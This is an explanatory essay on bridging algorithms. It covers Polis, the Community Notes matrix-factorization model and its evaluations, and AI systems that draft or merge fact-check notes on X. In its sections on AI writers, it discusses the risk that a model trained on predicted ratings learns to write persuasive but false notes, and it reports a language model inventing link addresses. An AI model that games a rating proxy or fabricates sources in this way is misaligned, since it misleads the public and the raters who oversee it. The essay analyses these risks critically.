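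There was no comparison group, and participants could see the votes on a screen as they came in. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that seeing the votes could pull people towards the prevailing opinion, which would narrow the spread even if the discussion had persuaded nobody. Participants gave an average score of 1.60 out of 2 to the statement that the event had helped them learn new perspectives.

### Setting an agenda and establishing facts

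The Uber consultation is good evidence that cross-group agreement can set an agenda. The survey reduced a dispute over Uber to a short list of demands that neither side opposed, such as insurance, and negotiators could act on most of them. It is much less certain that the same method would have worked without a minister's backing and a guaranteed meeting.

The Uber consultation provides little evidence about whether bridging can identify true statements. The survey asked for feelings, and participants mostly voted on what the rules should be. When they voted on a factual question, such as whether Uber's drivers were safer than taxi drivers, they split into the usual two groups. Accident records could have helped answer it, but Polis had no access to them and scored the disagreement the same way as a difference of values. If both groups had shared a false belief about safety, it would have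 scored as well as a true one. In vTaiwan, the background documents and the public meeting gave people a chance to catch such a mistake before it reached the regulations.

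## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

In Community Notes, ordinary users of X who sign up as contributors write short notes that add context or evidence to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a bridging algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether X displays the note. No editor at X approves a note before it appears, so much more depends on the algorithm than in vTaiwan, where people could examine the results before they became rules.

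### From a supermajority to bridging

Staff at Twitter, now X, had the idea for Community Notes in late 2019. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the designers, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that employees and professional fact-checkers were too slow, could check only a few posts, and lacked the trust of many users. Wikipedia's example suggested that volunteers could work faster and check more posts. The team showed mock-ups to people across the political spectrum, choosing heated subjects such as Covid and Donald Trump. People liked notes that dealt with the specific post and cited sources, even on posts by people they liked.

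The pilot, called Birdwatch, opened in the United States on 25 January 2021 with 500 participants. Twitter kept the notes on a separate site because nobody knew how good they would be. Birdwatch's first ranking rule required only three ratings and a helpfulness score of 0.5, according to Poynter (2021). Under this rule, when the YouTuber Tim Pool falsely claimed that the 2020 presidential election was rigged, the highest-rated note on his post supported him, with a score of 0.68.

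On 17 February Twitter raised the requirements to five ratings and a score of 0.84, so about 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". Only 126 of nearly 2,700 notes qualified. Three-quarters of those cited a source outside Twitter, compared with fewer than two-thirds under the old rule.

A supermajority can come entirely from one camp. At the end of February 2022, Twitter replaced its supermajority rule with a bridging algorithm, and researchers have since used the change for a before-and-after comparison. The programme was still small, with about 26,000 notes as of 24 February (Poynter, 2022). Twitter made the notes visible to all its American users that October and to the rest of the world in December. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Stanford and X, reports that contributors had submitted 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes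 by January 2025.

### Did the designers draw on Polis?

Baxter and colleagues recall spending a lot of time on variants of PageRank, which Google uses to rank web pages, when they were designing Birdwatch. They then built several kinds of algorithm and chose bridging because it performed best in their tests. They don't mention Polis, and the designers' own accounts don't support the claim in some later accounts that Birdwatch was an extension of it.

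Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter, give the technical description of the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022). They cite Polis as one of a few existing applications of bridging, so the team knew about it by 2022 and may have known about it earlier. They also note that the term "bridging-based ranking" appeared while they were developing their own system. Neither account credits Polis as a source, and the method comes from recommender systems, which Baxter had worked on before joining the project. The Twitter and Polis teams therefore probably reached a similar idea separately.

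### The model

Matrix factorization became famous as a way to recommend films. A film service has a table of ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, and most of its cells are empty. The software chooses a few hidden numbers for each viewer and each film that together reproduce the known ratings. It then uses those numbers to predict the missing ratings, so the service can offer each viewer a different list.

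Community Notes uses the same technique for nearly the opposite purpose. It estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its viewpoint, and then scores the note on what is left. Every reader gets the same result. The model predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n as follows:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Global mean | How favourably contributors rate notes in general |
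| iᵤ | Rater leniency | How much more generous this rater is than others |
| iₙ | Note score | The approval that the other terms don't explain |
| fᵤ and fₙ | Viewpoint factors | Where the rater and the note lie on the main axis of disagreement |

The model counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. To predict a rating, it includes the product of the rater's and note's viewpoint factors, which is positive when they are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. For example, if a note's factor is +0.8, the model adds 0.4 to the rating it predicts from someone at +0.5 and subtracts 0.4 for someone at −0.5. It makes no adjustment for a rater at zero.

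The software infers the factors from ratings alone. Negative factors roughly correspond to the American left and positive ones to the right, according to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The designers could also have used likes and other Twitter activity, but they wanted the algorithm to run on data they could publish. Baxter also argues that contributors have a reason to rate sincerely, since their ratings decide which notes people see.

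The software finds all the unknown numbers together by making this sum as small as possible:

Sum over all ratings of: (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part is the squared prediction error. The other two are regularization terms, which penalize large values so that the model doesn't overfit to sparse data. In the pilot, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had made eight, so Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

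They also limited each viewpoint factor to a single number. A second number reduced the typical prediction error on ratings held back for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073, and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to use more as the programme grew, but Selvam and colleagues report that X still uses one, for practical reasons.

In the core model, a note gets the status "helpful" if its score exceeds 0.40 and "not helpful" if its score is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between stay at "needs more ratings".

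### A worked example

In an invented example, two notes have ten ratings each. The raters are at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the axis, and the global mean and leniency add up to 0.2 for each rater. Subtracting this 0.2 leaves 0.8 of a helpful rating and −0.2 of an unhelpful one, which the note score and the viewpoint factors have to account for. The example leaves out regularization for now.

All eight raters at +0.5 find Note A helpful, and both raters at −0.5 find it unhelpful. This gives two equations:

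- At +0.5: note score + 0.5 × note factor = 0.8
- At −0.5: note score − 0.5 × note factor = −0.2

Adding them gives Note A a score of 0.3, and its factor is then 1.0. The score is below 0.40, so X doesn't show the note.

Note B has five raters in each camp, and four of the five in each find it helpful. The average remainder is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on both sides:

- At +0.5: note score + 0.5 × note factor = 0.6
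- At −0.5: note score − 0.5 × note factor = 0.6

The note's factor is zero and its score is 0.6, so X shows it.

Both notes have 80% approval. The model plots approval against viewpoint and fits a line through the average rating of each camp. The note's score is the height of that line at the centre. Note A's line is steep because its support comes from one end of the viewpoint range, while Note B's is flat. Another hundred enthusiastic raters at +0.5 wouldn't change Note A's score, because the average in that camp would stay the same.

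### What regularization changes

The penalty on the note score is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors. So when either the note's quality or shared viewpoint could explain a rating, using viewpoint adds a smaller penalty. The table shows the effect on the two notes and on a third, Note C, which all ten raters at +0.5 find helpful and no rater at −0.5 has rated. For simplicity, the raters' positions and the 0.2 stay fixed, although the real software would estimate them at the same time.

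| Note | Helpful ratings at +0.5 | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Score without penalties | Score with penalties | Score if the two penalties changed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| C | 10 of 10 | None cast | No single answer | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Regularization lowers all the scores a little, so a note needs more support to reach 0.40. In this example, a note equally popular with two equal camps needs more than 66% approval from each, compared with 60% without penalties. The difference between the penalties has a larger effect. If they were swapped, X would show the one-sided Note A.

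Note C is harder to judge because its ratings would perfectly fit either a good note with no slant or a mediocre note that appeals strongly to one side. The penalties make the model favour the second explanation, so Note C stays below the threshold until someone from the other side rates it. Wojcik and colleagues chose this caution because they thought showing bad notes would damage the programme's reputation more than leaving out good ones.

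Most notes in the pilot had one-sided support. When Wojcik and colleagues plotted note scores against viewpoint factors, the points formed a diamond, with the highest and lowest scores near the centre of the viewpoint axis. Baxter says the algorithm partly imposes this shape, and that different regularization might have produced a star or a curve, so the diamond doesn't by itself show that helpful notes are politically neutral. The designers also chose the 0.40 cutoff, which doesn't mark a natural boundary between good and bad notes.

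### Compared with Polis

Polis has to put someone near the boundary between two groups in one of them, whereas Community Notes can place that person at 0.05 on a continuous scale and make almost no adjustment for viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues present this as an advantage because they don't have to assume that distinct groups exist. A continuous scale would have suited Taiwan's Uber consultation, where Moats and Tseng found a blurred boundary between the supposed camps.

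Community Notes also fits its model only to real ratings and doesn't fill in missing votes. Its scores differ from Polis's even more. Polis multiplies support across groups, so low support in any group lowers the whole score. With two equal camps, Community Notes in effect averages their approval rates, then makes deductions for the global mean, rater leniency and regularization, so strong support on one side can partly make up for weak support on the other.

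The next table compares Note C with two more invented notes, each rated by 20 people in each camp. It uses the same assumptions as before and treats the camps as Polis opinion groups.

| Note | Approval in the two camps | Community Notes score | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 of 10, and no ratings | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| D | 20 of 20, and 8 of 20 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| E | 13 of 20, and 13 of 20 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

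Polis and Community Notes rank these notes in opposite orders. Polis ranks Note C first because its formula uses 50% agreement for a group that hasn't voted. The core Community Notes model gives Helpful status only to Note D, which most of the second camp found unhelpful, and narrowly rejects Note E, which had majority support in both camps. A further rule might block Note D, since *Community Notes by X* reports that X also checks a note's viewpoint factor as a final guard against polarized notes. But "people who usually disagree both approve" describes Polis's formula more closely than it describes the core Community Notes model.

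The single axis is a more serious limitation. The basic Community Notes model learns one axis from notes on every subject and applies it to all of them. A rater's position may come mostly from notes about American elections and still affect how the model treats that person's rating of a note about a war abroad. Polis builds a new map for each conversation, so the division it finds at least concerns the subject under discussion.

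The score doesn't reflect divisions between raters that the axis doesn't capture. For example, the two raters who found Note B unhelpful might belong to a religious minority that the note misrepresents. If that minority has members on both the left and the right, the note would still pass. A second dimension that barely improves predictions on average could still matter a great deal for a few such notes.

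### Layers around the core model

X's current system runs the model more than once and adds other checks. The most important addition in the original design is a filter on raters. After the first fit, the software gives each note a provisional status and compares it with the ratings people gave before they could have known the outcome. It drops raters who matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time and people whose own notes did badly, then fits the model again. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

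This removes careless raters, but it also removes some sincere ones who often disagree with the outcome. *Community Notes by X* objects that the system asks people to rate honestly while rewarding them for predicting how others will rate. New contributors face the same conflict, because they have to build up a record of ratings that matched the eventual results before they can write notes. The final scores therefore measure agreement among raters who tended to agree with the first round of results, rather than among everyone who took part.

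Other layers mostly make the system more cautious:

- **Uncertainty checks:** The software refits the model with extra, extreme ratings from imaginary raters. *Community Notes by X* concludes, with some hesitation, that a note needs to pass on the lowest of the resulting scores.
- **Tag filtering:** Raters can give reasons for disliking a note, such as unreliable sources. If enough of them choose the same reason, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50.
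- **Delays:** X holds every new note that qualifies for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 if a second model predicts that the note will lose its status.
- **Topic models:** X also scores notes on certain topics separately, and gives a note more time if its topic model has too few ratings to be confident.

Selvam and colleagues also mention safeguards against coordinated rating, such as the detection of groups who rate the same notes together.

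### Twitter's experiments

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed random samples of Twitter users who weren't in the pilot to find out whether the notes changed what people believed and whether people in both parties found them helpful. One group saw only a potentially misleading tweet, and another saw the tweet with a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a statement of the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with the note and rated how helpful the note was.

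A December 2021 survey of 7,387 people compared candidate algorithms using 38 notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. Those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. The percentages in the first two rows below are converted from the paper's unweighted statistical models, and the other rows show its weighted survey results.

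| | Notes chosen by the 84% rule | Notes chosen by matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tweet when shown no note | 23% | 32% |
| Agreed with the tweet when shown a note | 20% | 21% |
| Democrats who found the note helpful | 71% | 75% |
| Independents who found the note helpful | 41% | 51% |
| Republicans who found the note helpful | 35% | 47% |

These results favour bridging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The two methods chose notes on different tweets, and people initially found the tweets in the matrix factorization set more believable, so agreement had more room to fall. That comparison also rests on only 1,081 responses. The Republican figure of 47% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the gain among Republicans, the most important result for a bridging system, could be much smaller than the estimate.

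Twitter also used this survey to choose the algorithm, which tends to inflate the winner's score. A second survey, in April 2022, was a fresher test, with 15,935 people and 46 notes. The reduction in agreement was smaller, at 26%. This may be partly because the researchers included notes with scores as low as 0.30, which Twitter wouldn't have displayed. They didn't include notes chosen by the 84% rule, so the second survey can't confirm that bridging did better.

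In April, 64% of respondents found the notes at least somewhat helpful, including 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans, so bridging had not removed the partisan gap. The notes reduced agreement with the tweets by similar amounts in both parties but were more effective at persuading Democrats than independents to accept the notes' claims.

Notes made no significant difference when Wojcik and colleagues asked whether a tweet was accurate, instead of whether people agreed with its main claim. They suggest that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the notes may have changed fewer minds than the main result implies.

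None of these questions measures whether the notes were true. Wojcik and colleagues call a note "objectively informative" if it makes people less likely to agree with a potentially misleading tweet, and a persuasive falsehood could do that too. For ethical reasons, they removed three notes with factual errors before each survey, so the results describe a set of notes with fewer factual errors than the algorithm alone would have chosen.

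The last experiment ran on Twitter itself between 27 July and 27 September 2022. The company made notes visible to 20% of its American users and compared them with a control group who saw the same kinds of tweets without notes. People who could see the notes were 28–34% less likely to like a tweet and 28–30% less likely to retweet it. In the first two-week period analysed, likes fell from 1.45% of views to 0.96%. Wojcik and colleagues think the true effects were larger, because technical delays put some people in the wrong group.

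This is strong evidence that displaying notes reduces sharing. We can learn little about bridging from it, because Twitter compared notes with no notes, not with notes chosen in some other way. The main evidence that bridging chooses notes better than a supermajority does is the December survey, which is much weaker evidence.

### Adoption by other platforms

Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems, according to Selvam and colleagues. Meta displays notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Google has introduced them on YouTube, and TikTok calls its version Footnotes. *Facebook Community Notes*, a guide on the University of Notre Dame's website, explains that Meta looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree and judges this only from their rating histories.

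*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites reports that Meta had admitted more than 250,000 contributors to its Community Notes programme. TikTok claimed that 80,000 users qualified as contributors when Footnotes began in July 2025. Outsiders can't verify either figure because neither company publishes data on its contributors.

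Selvam and colleagues know of only two companies, X and Meta, that have publicly disclosed the bridging algorithms they use for fact-checking, and both use matrix factorization. TikTok and Google may use something quite different. Unlike Meta, X publishes its notes and ratings as well as its code, with a delay of about two days. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore recalculate a note's score on X, which users of the other platforms cannot do.

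## AI systems that write notes and predict agreement

Because X publishes its ratings, outsiders can use them to check the scores and train software. AI can do three jobs in a system like Community Notes. It can draft a note, which people still rate to decide whether it is shown. It can merge several existing notes into one, choosing which of the facts and sources people found to keep and how to word them. It can also predict how raters with opposing views would judge a note, which is the raters' own job. Unless people rate the note afterwards, they contribute to that judgment only through their past ratings of other notes.

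### Merging notes with a simulated panel

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *Supernotes* that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note display none. They suspect this is because many notes are too partisan in tone and useful facts are often scattered across several notes.

One example is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One contributor wrote that Biden had no authority to do so, citing the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans. Another wrote "He's not going to do it" and argued the point. A third reported that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. All three notes remained at "needs more ratings". The merged note, or Supernote, combined the legal point with the news about credit reports and dropped the argumentative tone.

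De and colleagues produced Supernotes by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini a post, various selections of its notes and the reasons raters had given for their ratings. They asked for a single note that people with diverse opinions would accept, and generated 100 candidates per post. They then rejected candidates that were biased or speculative, exceeded 280 characters, or contained links that weren't in the original notes. The most common fault was a broken link, found in 8% of candidates. Usually the model had cut a real address short, but occasionally it had generated one that didn't exist.

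A simulated panel of raters chose among the rest. De and colleagues trained a neural network on 2.1 million past ratings, then used it as follows:

1. The network receives 512 numbers representing the text of the post, 512 representing the note, and two representing a rater. These two are the rater's viewpoint factor and leniency from the Community Notes model.
2. It estimates the probability that this rater would choose helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
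3. The software draws one of the three ratings at random, using those probabilities, and does the same for every member of a randomly chosen panel.
4. Keeping the raters' numbers fixed, it finds the note score and note factor that best fit the simulated ratings.
5. The candidate with the highest note score becomes the Supernote.

The random draw in step 3 prevents inflated scores. If every panel member had a 70% chance of finding a note helpful, always picking the most likely rating would produce 100% approval, while random draws would produce about 70%. Drawing ratings at random reduced the average error in the predicted note scores from 0.16 to 0.09. In a test on existing notes, the panel identified the highest-scoring note on a post 70% of the time, almost twice as often as guessing would. On posts with more than three notes, it did so 49% of the time.

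De and colleagues then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 12 posts, without knowing which was which.

| | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by participants | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average rating (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Average note score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Participants also thought the Supernotes were clearer, better sourced and less argumentative. But their average note score was below the 0.40 needed for Helpful status, even though the experiment included only posts for which the panel had predicted a Supernote score above 0.40. Each Supernote had only about five human ratings, which may have lowered its score. De and colleagues also left out posts where the panel didn't predict that the Supernote would win, which inflates the 75.2% figure.

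In a follow-up with 20 people, participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so the panel improves on merging alone. Neither experiment tested accuracy. The software doesn't read the linked pages, so a mistake in the original notes can end up in the Supernote.

### Training a writer on community feedback

Supernotes can only merge notes that people have already written. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose letting AI write notes from scratch. The group includes three members of X's Community Notes team. AI and human notes would enter the same pool, and only humans would rate them. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who writes them. They expect AI to be better at quickly combining widely available information, and people to be better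 at breaking news, niche subjects and judging how readers will understand a post.

The ratings would also train the AI writer, through a process Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a small group of paid labellers typically compares pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. Here, the reward model would instead predict how raters of many different types would judge a note. The software would combine these predictions into an expected note score and adjust the AI writer to produce notes that score higher. The Supernotes panel uses a similar calculation, but only to choose among finished drafts.

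The paper is a proposal and doesn't test this training method. It discusses the risks, the most serious of which is that AI could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. If helpfulness ratings don't perfectly track accuracy, an AI trained to raise them may learn to sound neutral and assemble convincing evidence for a false claim. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters an AI critic that attacks the note and an AI advocate that defends it. The exchange could expose a misused source, but only to raters who take the time to read it.

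AI could also produce more notes than people can rate. X could reuse approved notes when the same claim reappears, although it would lose trust if it attached them to posts that people didn't think needed a note. It could also group near-identical drafts and show raters only a few. Li and colleagues also worry that human writers will lose interest, and that AI writers will settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They propose rewarding originality as well as the predicted score. In the longer term, they hope to attach notes to claims anywhere on the web, a version of "community notes for everything".

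### How AI note writers have performed on X

X announced a pilot for AI note writers on 1 July 2025. Developers connect their software to X through a programming interface, and the AI writers "must earn the ability to write notes", according to the launch terms quoted in BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. They can only write notes on posts that enough users have flagged as potentially misleading. X labels the notes as AI-written, and human raters judge them by the same criteria as any other note.

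*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) is the broadest evaluation. It was written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government regulation of content moderation. It covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 27 AI accounts were enrolled and 24 wrote notes. Those accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes over the period, and their share rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March.

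| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Reached Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful overall | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Reached Helpful status, politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Reached Helpful status, war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Median time from writing to first verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

The last row suggests that AI writers had not yet wasted raters' time on the scale Li and colleagues feared. But Purnell's headline measure of quality is misleading because it counts only notes that X's algorithm finally classed as helpful or not helpful. On this measure, AI writers have a "verdict success rate" of 88.8%, against 68.5% for humans. Four-fifths of AI notes had no such verdict. Many were waiting for ratings, but X had blocked others because their support came too heavily from one side. Purnell's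 figures imply, by subtraction, that this filter blocked about 15,500 notes, nearly half of all AI notes. If these count as failures, the AI success rate falls to 26%.

The same problem affects Purnell's forecast that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would reach Helpful status if enough people rated them. At a 26% success rate, about 1,800 would reach it.

The raw comparison in the table is also uneven because AI and human writers cover different posts. Many human notes warn about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly ignore, and about 18% argue that a post is not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. Li and Bakker (2026) provide a better comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

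In this comparison, 18.0% of the human notes reached Helpful status, against 13.1% of the AI notes. The human rate was about twice that of human notes in general and matched that of AI notes in Purnell's data. This suggests that much of the AI advantage Purnell found came from the choice of posts.

However, Li and Bakker's AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post. Where both human and AI notes existed, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22. Li and Bakker describe the scoring model's penalty as fixed for each note, so it lowers the score more when there are few ratings, although in the 2022 formula the penalty grows with the number of ratings. The delay also makes the similar times in Purnell's table less reassuring, since Purnell measures from when the note is written, not from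 when the post appears.

To correct for the handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference, but the shares reaching Helpful status did not differ significantly. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. This advantage is much smaller than the one Supernotes had in the survey, although Supernotes had human notes to build on.

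The political pattern is more worrying for a bridging system. Li and Bakker report that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher on average than human notes. In the version of their statistical model that compares these groups, the gain on the 0-to-1 scale was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Their main model implies that raters to the right of about +0.55 on the viewpoint axis preferred human notes. An AI writer could therefore improve its average score while gaining little support from one side.

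AI may help most by adding notes to posts that have no human-written ones. In Li and Bakker's data, 783 of the 1,597 posts had an AI note but no human one. Such notes can be useful without being better than human notes, provided that they are accurate and the posts need them.

### What raters liked and disliked

Both studies found that raters preferred the tone and sources of AI notes, but neither found that people who rejected a note complained less about accuracy when AI had written it. In Purnell's data, raters called the note argumentative or biased in 21.2% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, compared with 33.3% for human notes. They called it incorrect about equally often (31.9% and 31.6%). Li and Bakker found no significant difference in accuracy complaints either. Ratings aren't fact-checks, but these don't suggest that AI writers succeed by making fewer mistakes.

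The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. Purnell describes a note in which the AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character but failed to recognize that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker's AI writer made similar mistakes, even though it skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to find them misleading.

The studies differ on whether AI writers are better at identifying manipulated images and video. AI writers cited manipulated media as a reason for 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers, and Purnell attributes the difference to AI's natural advantage in detecting such material. But these figures don't show how often the writers were right. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Its strongest topics were health and conspiracy theories,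 where authoritative sources are plentiful.

### A few large contributors

A small number of accounts write most of the AI notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that one of them, Zesty Walnut Grackle, wrote 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November. A Tow Center analysis described in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes shown to the public each day. By May 2026 their share was apparently much higher, judging by the title of Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The accompanying chart tracks helpful notes, so the 50% is probably a share of the notes users see, not of all notes written.

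This concentration gives a few operators great influence over which subjects and languages receive notes. Purnell points out that X hasn't identified the operators or the models they use. Human raters can reject a slanted note, but their ratings can't make up for missing notes.

It is less clear whether AI is driving human writers away. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* put the number of people writing at least one note a month at 30,000–40,000 in 2024, and reported that it mostly fell in 2025. Some of that decline may have come before AI writers became active in September. Purnell found that human output stayed fairly steady until March 2026, but those data end before the growth Indicator reported.

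X has also introduced collaborative notes. When users flag a post, a language model drafts a note and human contributors rate it. Contributors can have some influence on the writing as well as on whether X displays it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines how people's responses affect the AI's text. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents another system, Community Writer, as an open way to increase coverage. Human contributors also decide whether its notes are displayed.

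### When a prediction replaces agreement

The network behind Supernotes takes only the text as input, so it can't check whether a linked source supports the note, as a human rater can. It also represents each rater only by viewpoint and leniency, so it can't predict objections specific to a minority whose members are spread across the viewpoint axis.

Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted score adds a further error, because that prediction is likely to be too high. Suppose 100 candidates all deserve a note score of 0.30, and the predictions vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the highest prediction will be about 0.55, although that note is no better than the others. Candidates for the same post resemble one another, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It may still help explain why Supernotes with predicted scores above 0.40 averaged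 0.32 when people rated them.

Training an AI writer on the predicted scores makes prediction errors harder to control. De and colleagues tested their network fairly, on ratings made later than the ones it had learned from, but the people who wrote those notes weren't trying to raise its predicted scores. A writer trained to maximize those scores would learn to produce whatever the network scores too highly, so accuracy on ordinary notes doesn't guarantee accuracy on that writer's notes.

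Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the raters' weaknesses. In a hypothetical case, 20% of raters in each camp check sources and the other 80% judge a note by how it reads. If 85% of those who don't check approve a polished but false note, and none of those who check do, its approval is 68% in both camps. In the previous section's simplified model, a note needed just over 66% approval from each of two equal camps to reach Helpful status. The false note would pass, while an accurate but clumsy note with 65% approval would fail. Requiring agreement from both camps would not prevent this, because both make the same mistake.

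The harm from a bad prediction depends on how the system uses it. If the prediction only determines which drafts go to human raters, the raters can still reject a bad note. Li and Bakker's note writer already used an automatic check of this kind, a model supplied by X that helps filter out opinionated wording. Discarding a good note is a harder error to notice, because nobody rates the note and the predictor never receives the ratings that would correct the mistake.

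Purnell would go further and let AI rate notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* proposes several AI raters with different political viewpoints, trained on past human ratings. Their ratings would carry less weight than human ratings, and X would label them and check them for bias. This would relieve the shortage of raters, but predicted agreement would then partly determine which notes the public sees. If the AI writers had learned from the same ratings, the AI raters might well share their blind spots. Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval algorithm had already used predictions in place of human ratings on live feeds.

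## Proposals for AI-assisted sensemaking built on bridging

R Street's proposal for AI raters concerns a single platform. Several writers on AI strategy (how society should prepare for much more capable AI) have broader proposals modeled on Community Notes and Polis. They want AI to help with sensemaking, which means turning many people's statements and evidence into a shared picture of an issue. They value bridging for different reasons, so their designs differ.

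### What its advocates think bridging is for

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, brought Community Notes into this debate with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed d/acc as an alternative both to building AI as fast as possible and to plans that give a small group control over it. d/acc means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

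Buterin classifies Community Notes as "info-defense". People often disagree about whether anyone has done anything wrong by posting something misleading, whereas nearly everyone agrees who the attacker is when a thief breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. An official fact-checker soon becomes a party to the dispute over a post. Buterin writes that Community Notes "has done a lot to help users identify truths and falsehoods", and he expects such tools to reduce fights over censorship.

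He had earlier proposed letting people pay to reduce the money a project received in one round of Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme for Ethereum projects. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that decentralized groups handle negative judgments much worse than positive ones. A note on a misleading post is also a negative judgment, but bridging at least stops one camp from imposing it alone.

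In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin compares the two best-known bridging systems, describing Community Notes as built for "highly adversarial environments" and Polis for "reasonably cooperative" ones. This matches how people use them, but he offers no evidence there that Community Notes withstands determined attack. He also responds to the criticism he found most compelling, from people working on AI safety, who argued that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for defensive tools to mature. Bridging has a minor role even in his own strategy, because his answer relies on legal liability and, if that proves too weak, on the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

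Audrey Tang and the economist Glen Weyl care more about cooperation. Their book *Plurality* is about technology that helps people work together across social differences. Buterin's *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) introduces the book's philosophy as a principled way to value freedom and democracy now that the internet has made communication abundant. The chapter *Augmented Deliberation*, by Weyl and Tang, says that Community Notes ranks by "collaboration across diversity". Tang has said that Community Notes is probably the plurality technology that reaches the most people, and that Twitter adopted the idea after Taiwan did. However, the designers' own accounts don't credit Taiwan.

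Weyl and Tang want to extend bridging from notes to whole feeds and replace the single axis with a map of many communities. A feed could then mark a post as bridging within a reader's church, town or political party. Weyl, Tang, Luke Thorburn and others have also proposed a platform model in which a stronger social fabric is an explicit output, according to a summary on civictech.guide's page about the GETTING-Plurality research network.

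They also partly answer Austin Clyde's worry that bridging would suppress useful conflict. A system that maps opinion can help people with an unrecognised view find each other and organise. A position with diverse support may also attract diverse opponents, which starts a new argument that doesn't follow the old divisions. The first point is a good defence of Polis, which displays the statements that characterise each group, but a weaker defence of a feed that only promotes what several groups already like.

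Buterin's goal of info-defence can conflict with Weyl and Tang's goal of cooperation. A false note that both camps accept would help them cooperate, at least until someone acted on it, but it would fail as info-defence. Weyl and Tang say that Community Notes separates a note's "objective quality" (their quotation marks) from its political appeal. The approval that remains after political appeal is removed measures quality only if raters can recognise quality.

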